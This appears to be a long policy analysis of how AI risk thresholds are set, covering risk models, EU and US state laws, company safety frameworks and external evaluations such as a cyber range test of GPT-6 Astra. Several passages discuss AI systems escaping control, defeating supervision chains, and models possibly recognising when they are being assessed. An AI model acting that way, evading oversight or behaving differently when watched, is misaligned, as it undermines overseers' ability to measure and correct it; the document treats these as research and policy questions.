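Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once an AI model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget. This threshold doesn't use the dollar figures, and they say it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They also propose higher thresholds for more advanced abilities. These thresholds are proxy targets, and the risk model serves mainly to explain why they matter.

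The proposed rule also has a statistical flaw. The authors require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run cannot decide the result. But with the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run in ten is enough. Ten runs can also miss the ability, because an AI model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten. A regulator could instead require the lower end to be above 5 per cent and run more trials, but it would then have to justify the 5 per cent. The authors chose a yes-or-no boundary partly to avoid arguing over such a number.

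### Why biology got no number

The same formula applies in principle to biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues decided not to put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and H is hypothetical. Analysts can check at least some of their cybercrime estimates against records of real incidents, but they would have to check biological estimates against other estimates.

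Existing tests cover only some of the steps in an attack. The best AI models score about 52 per cent on a hard test of virology troubleshooting, compared with about 22 per cent for experts. But an attack also needs materials and hands-on skill, and good advice can raise the overall odds only so much. If a step that depends on information already has a 50 per cent chance of success, perfect advice on that step can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The need for hands-on skill may become less of a barrier, since laboratory automation is starting to replace some of it.

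Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. They measure how much better people do on a laboratory planning task with an AI model's help. The improvement was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

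The paper describes the evidence that a future threshold would need, but doesn't give a number. Experts would have to estimate how much AI helps with the physical and hands-on steps in particular, and the threshold might apply once AI doubled the chance of success. I think leaving out a figure was the right decision. The forecasting studies showed that experts will supply a probability for almost anything if asked, and a number in a formula can easily look better founded than one from a questionnaire.

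### Targeting the speed of AI progress

For automated AI research, where AI systems do the work of improving AI, the paper proposes a threshold based on speed instead of expected harm. The threshold is AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. Nobody has seen such a process before, so analysts cannot put numbers on a pathway from faster research to a particular harm.

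The figure comes from reconciling two companies' definitions. Anthropic's refers to a doubled rate of progress, which produces a year's extra progress over one year. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, a company makes 15 months' progress in three months, which is also a year's extra progress.

Anterola and colleagues propose to measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 points in November 2025 to 161 with Mythos Preview 134 days later, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress had sped up 2.7 times but stayed under the threshold.

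This is the part of the paper that most resembles an inflation target, because anyone with the scores and dates can repeat the calculation. A company could still influence the result by choosing when to release a model. A gain of 21 points in three months would cross the threshold, but the same gain would be only about 2.5 times the trend if the company announced it after six months. Anthropic also chose the benchmarks in its own version of the index. The speed of progress doesn't translate into a probability of disaster. The paper argues that faster progress makes other risks worse because defences have less time to catch up. That is a sensible reason for more caution, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous five times the trend is than four.

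### Where other risk models get their numbers

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, builds its estimates from scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method. According to a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, analysts first use historical data to estimate the harm without AI. Experts then give ranges for how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each input, such as the number of attackers or the chance of completing a step. A computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

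The width of that final range depends on whether the experts' errors are related. Suppose three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about seven. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 27. Related errors are quite likely here, since an expert who overrates AI at one step will probably overrate it at the next.

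In SaferAI's cyber study, human experts worked through the estimates for only one of nine scenarios. SaferAI also used AI models to simulate experts, which is far cheaper. According to the workshop paper, different groups of human experts diverge, so even their estimates are an uncertain standard for judging the simulated ones. The simulated experts gave coherent and plausible answers, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is also circular, which could become a serious problem if the models learn to recognise when someone is assessing them.

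In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, favour Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. They argue that the networks suit AI because they can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and can represent causes that affect several steps.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI model writes scam emails much better than expected. If it does, the email filter and the employee who reads the message each miss half of them. If it doesn't, each misses 1 per cent. On average, each safeguard misses 5.9 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.35 per cent chance that both miss the same email. The network gives 2.5 per cent, about seven times as much, because it includes the shared cause. The network can also be used to infer a cause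 from its effect. If the filter misses a scam email, the chance that the AI model is better than expected rises from 10 to 85 per cent.

To estimate probabilities where data are scarce, the Berkeley group suggests treating an expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts a safeguard's failure rate at 10 per cent, and it then fails 9 times in 30 real tests. If the opinion counts as 20 observations, the combined estimate is 22 per cent. If it counts as 200, the estimate is under 13 per cent, so the tests barely change the expert's figure. Large networks also need many such judgements, since a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others can require 1,024 separate probabilities.

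Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a network for scam emails but don't use it to calculate a risk, so the method has not yet produced a range of expert estimates. They do warn that experts often disagree about how severe theoretical threats are. They also accept that society has to decide when a risk becomes intolerable, since this can't be determined by a network.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI. In their version, assessors go through a long list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and means of access. For each one, they imagine it at the highest level it could plausibly reach and ask what harm would become possible. They then assign each route to harm a severity band and a likelihood band, and record their evidence and assumptions.

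The numbers therefore come from the assessors' judgement, guided by reference examples. If each band spans a tenfold range, two assessors who choose neighbouring bands may differ by a factor of ten or more. Wisakanto and colleagues expect such differences and use a procedure adapted from the Delphi method to bring extreme estimates closer together. This helps a team agree on a report, but a regulator should also ask for the first-round estimates, because a team that began a thousandfold apart and settled in the middle knows much less than one that agreed from the start.

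### The Compton constant

Analysts can at least try to count the attackers when they model misuse. For loss of control, the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate a single overall probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI, called the Compton constant. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

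Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question during the war, later rejected that account. He said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not just unlikely. Physicists could be that certain because they understood the reactions involved, and no comparable theory exists for advanced AI.

In 2025, Tegmark, Joshua Engels and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a first step towards calculating the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. They measured how well AI models supervised each other in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and rated the models on a scale like the one used in chess. When the strongest AI was rated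 400 points above the first supervisor, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91 per cent, the calculated success rate of the whole chain ranged from 9 per cent in one game to 52 per cent in another. Tegmark has estimated the Compton constant itself at more than 90 per cent.

The experiments are useful for comparing methods of supervision, but they don't give a probability of losing control, because an AI that beats its supervisor in a game hasn't escaped human control. Calculating that probability would also require the chances that the AI tries to escape, that nobody notices in time and that nobody can switch it off. The result would be very sensitive to small errors. If ten levels of supervision each work 99 per cent of the time, the probability that all ten hold is 90 per cent, but if each works 90 per cent of the time, it is 35 per cent. The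 company thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compare describe what AI models can do or how fast they improve, and none is a probability of losing control.

### How to find out that a risk model is wrong

There have been no AI catastrophes to check a risk model against, so the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a meeting of 22 experts, explores other ways to test one. Its authors include developers of all three approaches just described, so they aren't outside critics, but they are frank about how little validation anyone has done.

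Even for cybercrime, the estimates are hard to check. The harmonization paper's $67.9 billion in added damage would raise the total by about 14 per cent, but estimates of that total range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Repeating the same survey every year would measure changes in damage more reliably than the total. But as criminals come to use AI for everything, records of attacks without it will disappear, and analysts will have no baseline for calculating how much damage AI adds.

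Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. Suppose the risk model assumes that 30 per cent of beginners can complete a harmless stand-in task with an AI model's help, but only 2 out of 40 manage it in a trial. A result that low would happen about once in 10,000 trials if the assumption were right, so researchers should revise the estimate. The workshop paper recommends designing more experiments for this purpose. However, a trial of one step can't show that the risk model's list of steps is complete.

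Analysts can also vary each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling an input hardly changes the result, an error in that input matters little. If a small change reverses the conclusion, readers know which input to question. These checks can expose a fragile risk model, but they can't show that a stable one is accurate, because its results may be consistently wrong.

A third kind of failure comes with time, because every risk model makes assumptions about attackers, defences and AI abilities that may stop being true. Participants at the workshop wanted a record of each assumption, with the evidence for it and the confidence placed in it, so that a new AI model or a new kind of attack would prompt a review of the assumptions it affected. Most participants preferred reviews triggered this way to reviews on a fixed timetable alone.

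Missing scenarios are the biggest problem for a legal limit. No risk model covers every route to harm, and many probably give only a lower bound on the risk. An estimate above the limit is therefore good evidence of a breach, but one below it is weak evidence of compliance. According to the workshop paper, a risk model may be good enough for choosing between safeguards but not for certifying that an AI system is safe.

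Some participants wanted AI companies to build the first version of a risk model, since they hold much of the information, and outside evaluators to challenge it with information of their own. No organisation should advise a company on a risk model and later audit it. Participants also liked the idea of several independent risk models and a body to draw them together, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, though they noted that governments have pressed that panel towards cautious conclusions.

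A detailed account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker, so participants favoured giving the full version only to trusted technical bodies. That is probably unavoidable for biological risks. But risk models are attractive mainly because people can see their assumptions and argue with them, and restricting access would leave much of that argument to a few people with clearance.

### A legal limit on modelled harm

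A legislature could order a regulator to keep the modelled harm from AI-assisted cybercrime below $1 billion a year. The order would be easy to state, and the regulator could respond to a rise by requiring stricter vetting of customers. But as with bank capital, a company could also meet the limit by changing the estimates. For example, it could bring the modelled harm down from $1.2 billion to $0.8 billion by persuading the regulator that its vetting was a third more effective than previously assumed.

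Changes in the estimate are more trustworthy than its level, provided the method stays the same. With the harmonization paper's inputs fixed, moving from GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview adds $12 billion a year to the estimated harm. The estimate rises whichever baseline is used, by $2.4 billion with the lowest and $24 billion with the highest. The direction could still be wrong if the new AI model helped defenders more than attackers, but critics can find the paper's assumption about this and dispute it.

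When statistics offices change a method, they normally publish the old and new series side by side for a while. An AI regulator could do the same whenever it revised an input. If the old method put the harm at $1.2 billion both before and after the revision, and the new one put it at $0.8 billion, members of parliament would know that the estimate had fallen because the experts had changed their minds, not because the danger had fallen.

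## What laws and company frameworks set as their targets

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws limits the probability of a catastrophe or the modelled harm from AI. The laws specify which models they cover and, in the two American states, how bad a disaster must be to count. Each company decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

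### Limits on risk and limits on ability

The 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues compares two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a company from raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold requires a company to add safeguards once its model can do certain things, such as talk a beginner through making a biological weapon.

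Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they directly address the harm people care about and can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two capability thresholds could easily allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A company that commits to a risk threshold in advance will also find it harder to decide, as the launch date approaches, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

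A target based on risk requires someone to estimate that risk, but the necessary knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. Tests of a model's abilities are much more reliable than such estimates.

The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a government will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a risk model indicates that an AI able to guide beginners through the hardest laboratory step would add 1 in 4,000 a year. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards have to cut the added risk by at least 60 per cent.

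Even then, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own risk estimates, because the capability is very useful or because the company distrusts the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it would prevent outsiders from showing that the company had exceeded its risk threshold.

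According to the paper, regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the number, but other industries give them surprisingly little guidance. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Maritime regulators did try to weigh deaths against benefits, which they measured by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it possible.

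### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each promised to publish a framework setting out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

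The commitments let companies define these thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how people would use the model. A company could therefore have published a maximum probability as a threshold. It could also decide what "intolerable" meant, taking advice from governments "as appropriate".

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the 2025 versions of 12 company frameworks in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from the original 16 signatories. All 12 use capability thresholds in some form, so companies free to choose a unit mostly chose what they already knew how to test.

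### Counting computation in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses a cruder measure to decide which models need the most attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

Engineers can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

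6 × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

and would be over the line. The company could still train and sell it. Crossing the line brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Compute thresholds work better as a filter than as a limit on danger. Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. A model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three. It would then fall below the European threshold while being just as dangerous. Meanwhile, the threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper.

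The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety warned about the second problem. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its powers to update the threshold or to consider thresholds based on ability.

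### What the European code requires

The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet the Act's requirements. The code tells companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. Companies may answer in numbers or in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A regulator could not compare such verbal answers with a numerical limit such as 1 in 10,000.

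Companies must then say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's abilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They must add a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss an ability or safeguards users get around. They must also explain why staying within the tiers keeps the overall risk acceptable, which is roughly the step from proxy to probability that usually goes unstated.

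CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but must do so beforehand, so they cannot adjust it to suit a particular release. This constrains each decision, but the constraint is weaker over several years because a company may revise its framework if it records what it changed and why.

The company has to send its justification to the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The Commission's power to demand information or order a recall was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The office could therefore end up setting a risk tolerance case by case as it accepts some justifications and rejects others. That would give it some of the goal independence that central bankers acquire when their mandates are vague.

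### Fifty people or a billion dollars

*California SB 53* (2025) is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

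New York adopted nearly the same definition. The original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lowered the threshold to more than 50. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

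These definitions settle part of what a catastrophe target would need, and they vary a great deal between institutions.

| Who uses the definition | How severe the event must be |
|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| xAI, for misuse (2025) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| UK National Risk Register, for "catastrophic" events | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage |
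| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| The sample catastrophe target | More than a million deaths |

The California and New York laws specify a severity but no probability or time period. A lawyer could argue that a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is immaterial for 50 deaths but material for a million. Because the laws set no probability threshold for either case, each company has to decide what "material" means when it assesses its models.

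Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promises to release nothing that fails a particular test more than 5 per cent of the time could be fined for a result of 6 per cent, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only to take appropriate measures. A company can also change its framework, provided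 that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would come closer to producing an official probability. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause incidents such as a loss of control. The department would also recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it by then.

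The bill sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Its main attraction is that a government department would measure the risk, instead of the company selling the model. But the department would have to rely on tests, which can show that a risk is large far more easily than they can show that it is small.

### What the leading companies promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had frameworks in 2025 with thresholds for dangerous models, though they used different units. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes and compares them.

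OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. It defined severe harm with the figures in the table above but didn't give an acceptable probability for it. Its clearest numerical threshold was for automated research and was based on the speed of progress.

Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels, abilities it associates with a "heightened risk of severe harm". It did not define "heightened" or "severe". It was more exact about model theft, and matched its levels to a published scale of how well a company protects its models. For the danger that a model might pursue its own goals, it described its levels as exploratory and attached no standard of acceptable risk to them.

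Anthropic's older policy also used capability thresholds, covering weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that the company admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. Anthropic kept a more detailed list of worrying abilities but shared it only with selected organisations, so the public could not check a model against it.

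Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, emphasizes a safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders review. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on.

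A risk report can cover more than a list of thresholds, including dangers that nobody thought to list, so it is probably a better way to understand a model. But a report makes it harder to hold a company to account than thresholds do, because readers can disagree with its reasoning without being able to show that the company missed a target.

### One answer in twenty

xAI's framework of August 2025 had the most precise number. The company tested its models on questions about biology and chemistry that they should refuse to answer, and would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20.

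This score is the share of questions on a particular test, not a probability of harm. If a terrorist tries 20 phrasings of a request, and each independently has a 1 in 20 chance of working, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. But the answer might be useless, or the terrorist might lack a laboratory, so two models with the same score could pose very different levels of danger.

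The choice of questions matters as much as the limit. A model that answers 12 of 200 questions has a rate of 6 per cent and fails. If xAI adds 100 questions that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4 per cent and the model passes without having changed. xAI might have good reasons to add those questions, but outsiders would find it hard to judge those reasons because xAI wrote the test for its own use.

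The limit does well on most of the four tests when judged as a goal in its own right. Anyone can understand it, and a company that misses it can retrain the model and try again. An independent laboratory could also make the measurement trustworthy by using its own secret questions. But a legislature couldn't work out from the limit how many deaths to expect.

### How reviewers scored the companies

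In a December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the rest scored below 10. No company combined a severity of harm with a probability of that harm. Almost none had asked outsiders or the public how much risk to accept, and none documented a process for deciding.

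There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Most of the reviewers work at SaferAI, which helped to write one of the 12 frameworks. The criteria come from a risk management method that treats an explicit tolerance as essential, so a company that considers probabilities meaningless would score badly however careful it was. The review also covered only what companies had written and did not assess their conduct.

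Stelling and colleagues report that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on successful attempts to evade them. But xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on forbidden answers seems fairly close to such a standard. The researchers may have counted it as a measure of the model's danger instead, since refusals can be used to assess either the danger or the safeguards.

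Their finding about tolerance is harder to dispute, because anyone can check the frameworks for a probability. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but that nobody else can examine it. If the company later accepts more risk, there is no earlier figure to compare with the new one.

### Whether companies could state a probability now

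The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, thinks reliable risk estimates have to come before risk thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm. But it points out that aviation's limits rest on long records and well-understood failures, while AI may fail in ways nobody has seen, and AI's effects depend on how millions of people use it. The paper calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

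Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI fields had a similar argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's account, some gave much the same reasons for not copying the probabilities used for reactors and aircraft. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements that went into it.

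The objection about nuclear power is only partly convincing. Engineers did have decades of experience with reactors before the American safety goals of 1986, but the commissioners kept those goals even though they considered the calculations too uncertain for licensing. An AI company could likewise state that it aims to add less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a million deaths, while using tests of its models' abilities to decide what to release. The forum's argument is a good reason not to block a model because of an unreliable estimate, but it does little to justify leaving the acceptable level of risk unstated.

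There is more agreement about who should decide how much risk to tolerate. The Berkeley group that models AI risk leaves the choice to society, and SaferAI's reviewers mark companies down for not seeking public input. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also calls for "inclusive public discourse" about which risks are worth the benefits. Companies still set the levels themselves, largely because no legislature has provided an alternative.

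The forum's report also describes a problem, which it calls "risk creep", that a public tolerance could help with. Some companies judge a model by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already make possible. If each new model may raise the total risk by 10 per cent, eight releases can more than double it, even though every company keeps to its rule. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but a careful company that adopted one could lose customers to a careless one without making the world much safer. A regulator could set one limit for all companies, at least within its own country.

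### Whether experts really choose the proxies

The evidence from flood defence and banking suggests that politicians may set a goal while experts choose the substitutes that matter in practice. AI law doesn't quite fit this pattern, because legislators themselves voted for the computing figures and the definitions of harm. New York's legislators changed the number of victims from 100 to 50. They also began defining a large developer by revenue instead of spending on computation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

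Legislators had help with these figures. The American figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations had already appeared in a 2023 presidential order, since revoked. California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year from 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, and the legislature makes the final decision on all of these definitions. Tucker recommends a similar division of labour, in which experts advise and politicians decide.

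But these figures mostly determine who has to follow the rules and what the rules cover. The companies set the thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they also produce most of the test results. In effect, they are required to set their own limits and then obey them. The companies employ experts, but unlike the Dutch flood engineers or the Bank of England's staff, those experts work for the businesses that the limits are meant to restrain.

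Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below a limit. The computing thresholds and the state definitions of harm are the easiest to enforce, but a company breaks no rule by training a large model, and nobody can observe a catastrophe's death toll in advance. Capability thresholds allow correction before a disaster, but their wording is often so loose that a company and its critics could disagree about whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed one.

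| Rule | Target or trigger | Unit | Who chose it | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which trigger extra duties | Training computation | EU legislators; the Commission can update it | The company |
| EU code of practice | Tiers of acceptable risk | Mainly model abilities | Each company, which must justify them to the AI Office | The company, with some outside evaluators |
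| California and New York, coverage | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Training computation and dollars | State legislators | The company |
| California and New York, harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Deaths, serious injuries and property damage | State legislators | Companies assess the risk; state offices collect reports of incidents |
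| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Levels of dangerous ability | Mainly test results and expert judgement | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers |
| xAI, 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions answered | Share of questions on a test | xAI | xAI |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | No limit | Likelihood of incidents | Nobody | The US Department of Energy |

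## What happened when AI thresholds were approached or crossed

Company thresholds mattered little until models began to approach them in 2025. In March, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed the company's early warning level for help with cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and misuse. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected that Google alone had decided how to measure its threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond.

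### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the upper level in OpenAI's framework. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, and it paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

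Measuring the ability took a lot of judgement. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

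OpenAI released Astra after it crossed the threshold, but had to add safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for Sol. Astra's 8.5 per cent failure rate would exceed a limit like xAI's 1 in 20, though the two tests may differ in difficulty and OpenAI also uses filters and account checks. A company can therefore publicly cross its own threshold without missing any target. It would miss one if it released the model with inadequate safeguards, but OpenAI's framework sets no number that outsiders could use to check whether safeguards are adequate.

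### An outside measurement

The best independent check came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers tests of Astra and its successor on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts from a computer with network access but no password, and has to take over the research department's Windows systems. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, give the results.

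| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

After twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate on this network is very likely above 78 per cent. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

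The test was easier than attacking a real network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip a stage of the attack. The network was also small and had no cloud services. Irregular, another outside evaluator, found a clearer limit to Astra's abilities. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "Elite". OpenAI's definition requires success against "many hardened" systems, so someone who thought only the Elite challenges were hardened could deny from these results that Astra had crossed the threshold.

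Even so, this is fairly close to how a statistics office measures inflation, because a public body with no product to sell wrote its own test and published the result. The timing was less useful, because the report came out almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra did.

The test also became much less useful immediately. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Models now succeed every time, so AISI can't use a higher success rate to tell whether the next one is more dangerous, though it can still compare speed and cost. An inflation index that couldn't go above 5 per cent would have the same defect. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law would need to let someone replace it every few months, and whoever chose the replacement would also decide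 how strict the law was.

### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company has treated its strongest models as CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026 it called this finding "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

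In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, a trial in which people used the model on two demanding research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new its ideas were.

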